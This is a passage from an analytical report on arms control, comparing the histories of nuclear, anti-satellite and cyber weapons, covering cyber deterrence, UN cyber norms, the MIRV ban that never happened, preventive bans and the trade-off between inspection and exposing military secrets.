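UN documents avoid both terms by referring to "information and communications technologies", or ICTs. This let the talks continue without settling the disagreement. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on UN talks in July 2026, still reports the authorities' view that the greatest danger is the use of these technologies to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs.

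### Borrowing nuclear deterrence

American strategists tried to apply the theory of nuclear deterrence to cyberspace. In 2011 Nye thought that the study of cyber strategy was about as old as the study of nuclear strategy had been in 1960, but that its ideas were only as developed as those of nuclear strategy in 1950.

In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Libicki (2009) asked whether a defender would know who had attacked, could threaten something the attacker valued, and could do so repeatedly. Nuclear strategists had worried a great deal about whether retaliation would get through, but could usually assume they would know whom to retaliate against.

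A cyber attacker can route an attack through servers in several countries, hire criminals, or leave clues that point to someone else. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Nye cites the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase. Many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

Mistakes of this kind weaken deterrence in two ways. Some attackers escape retaliation, and some states suffer it for attacks they didn't make. Suppose that retaliation would do a state 100 units of harm, and that victims correctly blame it for six in ten of its attacks. The state then expects 60 units of harm, on average, from an attack. But if victims would also wrongly retaliate against it two times in ten when it held back, it expects 20 units even without attacking. Attacking therefore adds only 40 units,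 so the state has less reason to hold back.

Nye argues that attribution is a matter of degree and has been improving. Governments can combine technical traces with human spies and intercepted messages, and private companies now also sell attribution. An attacker cannot be sure how much its victim knows. Persuading the public is harder. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it tried not to reveal its evidence, and many technical experts doubted the claim. Their doubts eased only after a leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korean networks, and the leak exposed a valuable source.

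Secrecy makes it hard for a government to show how it would retaliate with cyber weapons. A nuclear power can test a bomb and parade its missiles, but a cyber weapon often relies on a software flaw that the target does not know about, and demonstrating the weapon helps the target repair the flaw. Governments can advertise that they have cyber forces, but can say little about what those forces could do to a particular opponent.

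Using a cyber weapon can also ruin it. Libicki writes that cyberattacks "deplete themselves quickly", because victims fix the weakness that let the attacker in. A victim can also publish the attacker's code so that others can protect themselves. Nye notes that this might count as disarming the attacker, and that it works even if nobody knows who the attacker was. Retaliation may also fail for more ordinary reasons. A government may spend years getting into a rival's power grid, then lose access when an engineer replaces some equipment. Even a successful attack may do more or less damage than planned, since the attacker rarely has a full map of the network.

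The volume of attempted cyber intrusions also makes them hard to deter. By 2013 the Pentagon was reporting more than 10 million a day, nearly all of them trivial. A nuclear explosion crosses an obvious line, whereas cyber operations range from defacing a website to cutting off electricity. Spying is far more common than sabotage, but the same hidden code could serve either purpose. A threat of severe punishment for every intrusion would be no more believable than Dulles's threat of massive retaliation. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whom Nye quotes, wrote that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else."

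The speed of cyber attacks adds another difficulty. Nuclear commanders might have had 30 minutes between a warning and the arrival of missiles, while Nye estimated that a computer might have 300 milliseconds to block hostile code. No official could approve each response in that time, so governments would have to write the rules in advance and let machines apply them.

Nye responded to these problems by broadening the idea of deterrence. He described four means of discouraging an attack:

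| Means | How it works | Must the victim know who attacked? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The victim retaliates, with cyber operations, sanctions or force | Yes | Attribution is slow and uncertain |
| Denial | Good defences and quick recovery make an attack pointless | No | Skilled state agencies still get in |
| Entanglement | The attack would also damage the attacker's own economy | No | It has little effect on isolated states such as North Korea |
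| Norms | The attacker loses standing with other countries | To some extent | The gain may be worth more than the reputation |

This is a more realistic picture of why states hold back, but it is also harder to test. If a quiet year could be due to any of the four, almost any restraint counts as deterrence. Nye acknowledges that it is difficult to show why a particular state held back. The debate has not produced anything like the synthesis that nuclear strategists reached in 1960 and 1961, and Soesanto's *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* describes the whole of it as "a melting pot of ideas, concepts, and experiments".

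### Persistent engagement

The political scientist Richard Harknett thought the United States should stop relying on deterrence in cyberspace. He debated the point with Nye in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (Harknett and Nye, 2017) and developed an alternative with the defence researcher Michael Fischerkeller.

They argue that rivals are in constant contact because everyone shares the same connected networks. A rival can gain a great deal from many intrusions that are each too small to justify a war, so a country that waits for a serious attack before retaliating will keep losing ground. In their view, it should instead work continuously in foreign networks to find hostile tools, expose them and disrupt operations before they reach its own networks. Its rivals would have to spend time and money rebuilding, and each side would gradually learn from experience what the other will tolerate.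 Schelling had hoped that unwritten limits on nuclear weapons would emerge in a similar way.

US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted this approach in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement". That September, the Defense Department's new cyber strategy promised to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, even if it fell below the level of armed conflict. Around the time of the US midterm elections in November, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. It has also sent teams to allied countries, at their invitation, to look for hostile code in their networks.

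Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, warned in 2019 that the strategy could make conflict worse, since a rival might respond to disruption by attacking more. Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, pointed out that the servers attackers use are often in friendly countries, which may not want American operators working in their networks without permission. The strategy also failed to detect a very large operation in 2020, when Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a SolarWinds network software update that up to 18,000 customers installed. A private security firm discovered it that December.

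Supporters reply that no strategy stops all spying and that the feared escalation has not happened. But the lack of a war since 2018 does not show that persistent engagement is safe, because no cyber operation had started a war before then either.

Changes in US cyber strategy also made treaty limits less attractive to Washington. The Pentagon's 2011 strategy stressed defence, and its 2015 strategy put more weight on retaliation. By 2018 the United States was relying on access to foreign networks to defend itself, so it had little reason to sign a treaty against entering them.

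### Limits on targets instead of weapons

Even a government that wanted a treaty would have had trouble writing one. Nye notes that a single line of code may separate a weapon from an ordinary program. A program that wipes a lost phone can also be used for extortion. Inspectors could hardly prove that a country had no hidden cyber weapons, and a country that gave its weapons up could quickly write new ones. Satellites made it possible to count missile silos, but nobody has found a comparable way to count cyber weapons.

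Nye thought a taboo on attacking certain targets was more promising than a ban on certain weapons. The UN was already moving that way through its Groups of Governmental Experts, small committees in which officials from selected countries worked by consensus. There were six of them from 2004 onwards. The first failed to agree on a report. In 2013 the third agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. In July 2015 the fourth, with members from 20 countries including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms:

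| States should not | States should |
|---|---|
| Knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts | Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and secure |
| Conduct or knowingly support operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure | Consider all the relevant information before blaming someone for an incident |
| Harm another country's computer emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks | Help each other to prosecute criminals and terrorists |
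| | Respect human rights online, including privacy |
| | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| | Respond to requests for help when another country's infrastructure is under attack |
| | Protect the supply chain and try to stop the spread of malicious tools |
| | Report software flaws responsibly |

The norms do not prohibit states from developing or stockpiling cyber weapons, or from spying. One norm is against damaging critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals, but a state can place code in a rival's power grid without clearly breaking it, provided that it does not use the code to cause damage. These gaps made it easier for the major powers to agree, much as it helped in 1967 that the ban on orbiting bombs did not cover their missiles.

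### Failure in 2017 and a permanent forum

The next group of experts broke up in June 2017 without a report. Its members had accepted that international law applied, but they disagreed about what followed from that. The United States and its allies wanted the report to say that a victim could defend itself or take countermeasures, and that the laws of war limited cyber operations. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and justify unilateral punishment. Russia and China reportedly had similar concerns. The American delegate, Michele Markoff, complained that some countries seemed to want no limits on what they could do. Both sides had a point, because rules for lawful retaliation restrain states but also permit certain attacks.

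In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies: a Russian-backed working group open to every state and another group of experts backed by the United States. Both endorsed the norms in 2021. A second open working group followed and, after four years, adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). Its main result was an agreement to create a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism.

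The forum held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. States adopted the agenda for 2026 and 2027, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They disagreed over whether the chair could choose the leaders of two smaller groups, one on threats to infrastructure and one on helping countries build up their defences. Both groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

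States still disagree in the new UN Global Mechanism about whether cyber rules should be legally binding. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation called for legally binding agreements in July. Other governments think the existing norms are enough and that states should concentrate on carrying them out. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that the consensus rule effectively gives every state a veto. Global Partners Digital (2026) had warned in April that reading consensus as unanimity could slow the forum down. States also have the right to block outside organisations, and used it to exclude 50 of the 92 that applied, many of which run networks or respond to attacks.

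EU Cyber Direct expects progress on practical matters rather than a treaty. One possible area is the UN's directory of points of contact, a list of officials whom governments can call about a cyber incident, which the Russian delegation also wants to improve. Agreement on the law looks further away. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states had published their positions on how international law applies to cyberspace by October 2026.

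Governments have made more progress against cybercrime, where they do not have to limit themselves. In 2011 Nye suggested starting with cooperation against criminals and terrorists, because the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons before they limited their own. The UN adopted a treaty against cybercrime in December 2024.

### Regional measures and hotlines

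Governments also adapted the confidence-building measures that armies and navies had used during the Cold War. In December 2013 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki process and includes the United States and Russia, adopted eleven voluntary measures for cyberspace, and it added five more in 2016. States name points of contact, share their views on threats, and consult each other when an incident might raise tensions. They can also exchange lists of the terms they use, which helps each side understand the other without changing its own vocabulary.

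These measures did not prevent attacks on Ukraine, an OSCE member. Like the Incidents at Sea agreement, they were better suited to preventing misunderstandings than deliberate attacks. Observers could watch a military exercise, but no OSCE measure lets a state inspect another's cyber forces.

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links between their countries. Technical teams would exchange information about malicious code, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would pass on urgent questions about cyber incidents, and senior officials would have a direct telephone line. According to Nye, the United States used the link between the centres eight days before the 2016 presidential election to warn Russia about its hacking. Russian activity seemed to slow, and the administration called the warning a success. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals by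 releasing stolen Democratic Party emails. The United States was able to deliver its warning through the channel, but it is unclear whether the warning had any effect.

### The US–China agreement on commercial theft

Economic spying provides the clearest test of whether an agreement can change behaviour. The United States accepted that governments spy on each other for political and military reasons, but objected when they stole trade secrets to help their own companies. China did not recognise this distinction.

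In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial secrets, and China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015 American officials increased the pressure by signaling that they were considering sanctions. On 25 September, as Nye recounts, Obama and President Xi Jinping promised that their governments would neither hack to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage nor knowingly support others who did.

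The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that it had found about 60 active intrusions by China-based groups in early 2013 but fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The charges against the officers may have contributed. Xi was also fighting corruption in the armed forces and bringing their hacking units under central control, so some of the drop may have had little to do with American pressure. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

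The improvement did not last. By late 2018, with the two countries in a trade war, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement. American prosecutors then charged two Chinese citizens with a long campaign of commercial theft on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. The agreement probably helped reduce theft for a time, but it was backed by a specific threat of sanctions, which the UN norms lack.

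### Did the norms change behaviour?

States appear to have violated the norms several times since 2015. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed on the norms, a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In June 2017 the NotPetya program spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, causing about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. In February 2024 the United States and several allies said that Chinese hackers had spent years inside American energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a conflict, which China denied. Sceptics conclude that states follow the norms when it suits them.

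Supporters answer that a norm can matter even when states break it, as the ban on chemical weapons does. Governments accused of attacking infrastructure deny it instead of claiming a right to do so. Norms also give other countries a shared standard to apply. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies jointly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and sanctions followed. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang at American request, in line with the norm on the use of a state's territory. But the United States had been pressing Russia for months, and cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February.

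Supporters can also point out that no major power has carried out a devastating cyberattack on another in peacetime. The norms are only one possible reason. Even before 2015, states had reason to hold back because large attacks are difficult, would hurt the attacker's own economy, and could provoke retaliation with conventional weapons.

There is fairly good evidence that the norms have changed how governments talk about attacks and respond to them, but much less that they have changed which operations governments carry out. Most of those operations are secret. In 2017 Nye judged that cyber norms were largely at the first stage of development, in which a few governments promote a rule that others have not yet absorbed. He also noted that the US military treated small nuclear weapons as normal equipment in the 1950s, and that the taboo against using them took decades to form.

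## How long were the gaps, and is it better to start early?

The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests came 18 years after the first atomic test. Anti-satellite weapons are still not limited by any treaty after 62 years, nor are cyber weapons after 16. These figures are based on the dates of each weapon's capability, concept, doctrine and first agreement.

| | Nuclear weapons | Anti-satellite weapons | Cyber weapons |
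|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1945 | 1964 | 2010 |
| Concept | 1946 | 1978 | 2009 |
| Doctrine | 1954 | 1982 | 2015 |
| Agreement | 1963 | None by late 2026 | None by late 2026 |
| Years from capability to concept | 1 | 14 | −1 |
| Years from capability to doctrine | 9 | 18 | 5 |
| Years from capability to agreement | 18 | 62 and counting | 16 and counting |
| Years from concept to agreement | 17 | 48 and counting | 17 and counting |

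Nearly every entry depends on a judgment about what counts, and somebody else could reasonably choose differently:

| Entry | Reason for it | Another defensible choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear capability, 1945 | First test and use | 1948, when the stockpile neared a hundred bombs | Gaps from capability shrink by 3 years |
| Nuclear concept, 1946 | Brodie on retaliation, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report on control | 1960, when the theory of arms control took shape | Capability to concept grows from 1 to 15 |
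| Nuclear doctrine, 1954 | Dulles on massive retaliation | About 1965, with assured destruction | 9 becomes 20 |
| Nuclear agreement, 1963 | Partial test ban, since the 1959 ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica covered only one continent | 1972, the first limits on missile numbers | 18 becomes 27 |
| Anti-satellite capability, 1964 | American missiles on Johnston Island | 1962, when Starfish Prime ruined satellites | Gaps from capability grow by 2 |
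| Anti-satellite concept, 1978 | Governments had to work out what to ban before the Helsinki talks | None yet, since they never agreed on what a weapon was | 14 becomes 62 and counting |
| Anti-satellite doctrine, 1982 | The US Air Force's first manual on space doctrine | 1977, when President Ford ordered a new weapon | 18 becomes 13 |
| No anti-satellite agreement | No treaty limits these weapons | 1967, counting the ban on bombs in orbit | 62 and counting becomes 3 |
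| Cyber capability, 2010 | The public learned of Stuxnet | 2007, when an early version was already circulating | Gaps from capability grow by 3 |
| Cyber concept, 2009 | Libicki's study of deterrence | 1998, when Russia suggested a ban | −1 becomes −12 |
| Cyber doctrine, 2015 | The Pentagon put more weight on retaliation | 2018, with "defend forward" | 5 becomes 8 |
| No cyber agreement | The UN norms are voluntary | 2015, counting the norms | 16 and counting becomes 5 |

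The date chosen for the nuclear concept makes the most difference to the argument over whether theorists made the treaties possible. The gap between concept and agreement is 17 years if counted from 1946, but only three if counted from 1960. Both figures are accurate, so people who credit the theorists can cite the shorter gap and sceptics can cite the longer one.

Under most of these choices, doctrine took five years or more. The gaps do not get steadily shorter or longer from weapon to weapon, so they are a poor guide to how long doctrine for a new weapon will take. Anti-satellite weapons have an arms-control concept but still no agreement, which suggests that having a concept does not reliably lead to one.

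The table also leaves out how long agreements last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

### Bans made in advance

Giving up a weapon should be easier before anyone has it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Case for Preventive Arms Control* (2017) argues for assessing a technology's risks during research, before "military covetousness" makes a considered decision difficult. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, add that armed forces do not yet rely on a new weapon for defence. Several agreements were made before the weapons they covered were in wide use, or are often said to have been. Their value as evidence for starting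 early depends on whether the states that signed them gave up anything they wanted.

| Agreement | What it banned | What states kept | Did they give up anything they wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons, for five years | The right to start again afterwards | Little, because balloons were too inaccurate |
| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | Projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas | Gas released in other ways | Little, because nobody had developed the shells |
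| Hague declaration on bullets, 1899 | Bullets that expand in the body | Ordinary bullets | Yes, Britain was already using them |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Military staff and equipment for research | Very little |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast | Missile submarines and underwater microphones | Very little |
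| Environmental modification treaty, 1977 | Hostile changes to nature with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Research and smaller-scale methods | Little |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Lasers for aiming, measuring distance and damaging equipment | Something, though not much |

Antarctica mattered so little militarily that in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspection of its stations there while refusing inspectors at home. A missile fixed to the seabed had few advantages over one on a submarine. The Soviet Union first proposed banning all military uses of the seabed, but the United States refused because it had microphones there to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty did not ban the microphones.

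The 1977 ban came after the weapon had been used. From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to wash out enemy supply routes, but could not show that this had achieved much. The treaty might not cover a similar operation today, because negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres.

Aerial bombing is the closest case to a controlled test of timing, because governments considered the same rule twice. Most of the great powers accepted the five-year ban in 1899. By 1907 aircraft looked more useful, and France, Germany and Italy, which led in building them, opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now supported renewing it because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. In this case, starting early helped governments agree to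 a ban but did not prevent bombing once aircraft were capable of it.

The ban on expanding bullets is the best example of a state giving up a weapon it valued, but it hardly came in advance. In 1899, Britain was already making the bullets near Calcutta and argued that it needed them for colonial wars. Worried about its reputation, it accepted the ban in 1907, although some officers still wanted the bullets.

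Blinding lasers are a stronger case. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) says the protocol marked the first time in over a century that countries had banned the use of a specific weapon before it was widely deployed. According to Human Rights Watch, the lasers were about to enter full-scale production. The United States cancelled a research programme shortly before the conference, so it gave something up. But armies doubted how useful blinding lasers would be, and could keep the other lasers they valued most.

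The ban also came later than it seems. Sweden first proposed it in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but for years many governments regarded such lasers as science fiction. They began to take them seriously in early 1995, when a Chinese company started openly marketing one. The campaign for a ban therefore started early, but governments agreed to it just before the weapon could spread.

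In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it. They build on research by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who reach much the same view. Most advance bans, including the ban on bombs in orbit, fit this view because they covered weapons that states saw little military value in at the time. Such bans may still be worth having, because governments often misjudge how valuable a weapon will be, and a ban that requires them to give up little now could rule out a weapon they would want later.

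### Missiles with multiple warheads

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, are a harder test because the American armed forces badly wanted them. President Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, mainly to get American missiles past a Soviet missile defence.

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American archives to trace several missed chances for a ban. In January 1967 State Department experts drafted a ban on testing any new strategic weapon. By mid-1968 Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a ban on multiple warheads, but kept quiet to avoid a fight with the military. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968. A few days later Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the arms talks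 planned for that autumn did not begin.

The talks finally opened under Nixon in November 1969. By then Congress had discussed the danger of multiple-warhead missiles at length. A House subcommittee had heard 15 witnesses that summer, and 113 members had sponsored resolutions calling for a halt to testing and deployment. The subcommittee's report, *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1969), warned that the missiles would make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis.

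The subcommittee also worked out why timing mattered so much:

1. Each country could observe the other's flight tests from outside its territory.
2. Neither could see how many warheads were inside a missile once it was in a silo.
3. After one side had tested the weapon enough to trust it, the other would have to assume that it was deploying it.

The report called this the "point of no return". The Pentagon planned to finish its tests in June 1970, 22 months after the first one, and the talks opened only about seven months before that date. The subcommittee did not think a ban would be simple, because the Soviet Union might hide tests by releasing only one warhead, launching from deep inside its territory, or scattering material to confuse American radar. It therefore wanted extra rules on how each side could launch missiles.

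Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, argued that both countries should "stop where we are" on missile launchers, missile defences and multiple warheads. He warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would shift the arms race to whatever the agreement still permitted. His agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles could eventually carry 3,200 warheads. Smith did not know whether Moscow would accept his plan, and Nixon forbade him to propose it.

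Wheeler (1969) set out the military's objections that August in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. He argued that the United States needed the warheads to offset Soviet missiles then under construction, that it might fail to detect unusual kinds of test, and that Moscow had broken an informal halt to nuclear testing in 1961. He also predicted that the Soviets would be very suspicious of an offer to stop testing if they thought the Americans had already proved the technology. That was a good argument against a late offer and a reason to have made one sooner.

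In April 1970 each government proposed a ban that suited its own position:

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American offer would have let the United States keep building a weapon it had nearly finished testing, while barring the Soviet Union from testing one. The Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union catch up through testing, and neither side could have checked what was inside the other's missiles. Kieninger shows that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and fail in the talks. It insisted on inspectors because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse them, although an official advisory committee and Kissinger's scientific advisers thought the United States could monitor a ban without them.

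The talks had resumed in Vienna on 16 April. The next day an air force crew in North Dakota lowered the first Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into its silo. It went on alert on 19 August, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *50th anniversary first Minuteman III placed on alert at Minot*. With American testing complete, the Soviet Union would no longer accept a ban on tests alone. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads.

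Soviet tests followed in 1973 and deployment in 1974. Kissinger had told a colleague in March 1973 that equal numbers of these missiles on both sides would make it "a first strike world again". That May he asked Leonid Brezhnev to stop testing multiple warheads on land-based missiles, though the United States would have kept its own. Brezhnev flatly refused. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010), each side had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles in 1975, and by 1980 the American total was unchanged but the Soviet total had risen to 5,630.

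Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon replies that Kissinger and every other key participant had known the consequences. The documents support Krepon. By the end of 1969 the United States had a theory of why MIRVs were dangerous, a way to observe tests, a forum for talks and considerable support in Congress, but the president did not want to give up a weapon in which his country led.

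The Nixon administration did have a case for not seeking a ban on multiple warheads. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird later argued that they were the only affordable answer to Soviet factories making 200 to 300 missiles a year, because Congress would not pay for more American missiles. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, thought the refusal to seek a ban had harmed American security, but he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept one and also persuaded Moscow. The best chance for a ban was probably before August 1968, because neither country would then have had to give up a weapon it had tested.

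### The case for waiting

Rules written early can fail because their drafters have to guess how a weapon will develop. The 1899 declaration banned gas delivered by projectiles, so it did not cover the chlorine that Germany released from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A 1907 rule protected "undefended" towns from bombing, but air defences turned out to be too weak for the distinction to help much. Lamberth and Scharre give both examples, and an old rule requiring submarines to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to follow this rule early in the First World War, but found that it left submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed ships.

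A ban can also outlast the reason for it. Police forces now use expanding bullets, which are banned in war, because these bullets are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. The Collingridge dilemma applies to treaties because the people who write a rule early know the least about what it should say.

Limits can also shift competition to something worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that talks on limiting launchers hastened the arrival of multiple warheads, because each side wanted more from every missile it could keep. The United States started its multiple-warhead programme in 1965, before the talks, so they cannot explain why it began, but the launcher limits probably did encourage both sides to add warheads later.

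Some of these problems have remedies. The laser protocol banned weapons designed to blind people, whatever their power or wavelength, so it did not depend on predicting the technology. An expiry date lets governments correct a mistake, though in 1907 it also let them drop the ban on aerial bombing just as the ban began to matter.

### Early groundwork and later treaties

Even if a treaty should wait, governments can start earlier on definitions, measurements and contacts between experts. The seismologists' group began work in 1976, 18 years before negotiations on a complete test ban opened. Governments added the laser ban to a 1980 convention designed to take new protocols, so campaigners did not have to create a forum.

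A failed or narrow rule can also lay the groundwork for a later one. Lamberth and Scharre argue that new limits often build on old ones. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets made it harder for Britain to defend expanding bullets in 1899. Governments never adopted the air-warfare rules that a commission of jurists wrote in 1923, but in 1977 they agreed on detailed rules for attacking targets on land from the air. Bombers destroyed dozens of cities in the 54 years between, so groundwork is a poor substitute for an agreement when a war is coming.

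Early groundwork also does little against a government that does not want to agree. In 1970 the White House used verification, the subject experts had studied most, to block a ban on multiple warheads. The case for early groundwork is that the period in which an agreement is possible may be short. For multiple warheads, it lasted less than two years from the first test, too little time to both invent a monitoring system and negotiate a treaty.

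This comparison is not a proper test of whether starting early helps. The table covers only three weapons, and the same few governments dominate all three histories. The advance bans that held mostly covered weapons of little military value, so it is hard to tell whether they held because they were early or because few governments wanted the weapons. The State Department's 1967 draft survives in an archive, but other proposals probably left no trace, and leaving out failed proposals makes early action look more successful than it was. Successful early restraint may also be overlooked, because people write few histories of weapons that nobody built.

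## Which obstacles recur across the three histories?

Early groundwork cannot make every negotiation succeed. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons ended that month without an agreement. Relations between the two governments were the same in both cases, so some of the obstacles must lie in the weapons themselves.

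### How much inspection is too much?

If two rivals both build up their arms and end with the same balance as before, each could have saved money by agreeing not to start. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) asks why governments seldom make such agreements. It argues that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a country can let inspectors in to show that it is not cheating.

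As in 1946, thorough inspections also show the inspecting country what to attack. An agreement therefore needs inspections thorough enough that countries gain nothing by cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting country would do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned.

Suppose a country would gain 40 units by cheating unnoticed and lose 60 if inspectors caught it. Its expected gain from cheating falls to zero when the chance of detection reaches 40 per cent, because 0.6 × 40 equals 0.4 × 60. Suppose also that the inspecting country gains 30 units from keeping the agreement. It would lose 10 units by attacking without inside information, but an attack becomes more attractive with each percentage point that inspectors add to the chance of detection.

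| | Inspectors learn few other secrets | Inspectors learn many other secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Added value of attack per point of detection | 0.5 | 2 |
| Detection needed to deter cheating | 40% | 40% |
| Value of attack at that level | −10 + 20 = 10 | −10 + 80 = 70 |
| Value of keeping the agreement | 30 | 30 |
| Highest safe level of detection | 80% | 20% |
| Levels that satisfy both sides | 40% to 80% | None |

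In the right-hand column, safe inspections would catch only one cheat in five, and inspections good enough to deter cheating would invite an attack, so no compromise between the inspectors and their hosts can solve the problem.

Satellites can improve detection without the agreement exposing more military secrets, because they collect the same secrets with or without it. If satellites alone gave a 25 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to add only 15 percentage points to reach 40 per cent. An attack would then be worth 20, less than the agreement. If satellites alone reached 40 per cent, inspectors would be unnecessary.

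The monitoring an agreement needs also depends on how much a side could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance less. Schelling reached a similar conclusion about missiles in 1960.

They test the argument on three settings: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

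| Negotiation | Could rivals check from outside? | What inspectors might have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes, because the ships took years to build in the open | Nothing, because the treaties used no inspectors | Treaties |
| Armies and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | No, because conscripts and civilian factories could quickly switch to war | Weak defences | No agreement |
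| Missile freeze, 1964 | Not well enough | Missile and space-launch sites | No agreement |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Nothing, because the agreement used no inspectors | Agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because many were mobile | Secrets at almost any missile site | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, under narrower rules | Treaty |
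| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | Saddam Hussein's personal security | No lasting deal, then war |

British ministers between the wars worried that inspectors would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard", Britain's shortage of military supplies, and that France would then stop believing its promise of help against Germany. In Iraq, the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspectors at sensitive sites even after suspending its programmes, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

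The naval case is the most convincing because the same countries, in the same years, limited ships, which they could count, but not aircraft, which they couldn't. The two rounds on intermediate-range missiles are harder to interpret. American engineers devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. But Gorbachev had also come to power between the rounds, and Soviet leaders had decided that their officers were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

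Governments can also use the trade-off as an excuse, as the White House did when it demanded inspectors for a ban on multiple warheads in 1970. This fits Gallagher's view that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

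*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly every technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, so that fact alone explains little, and the paper looks at two other features.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart.

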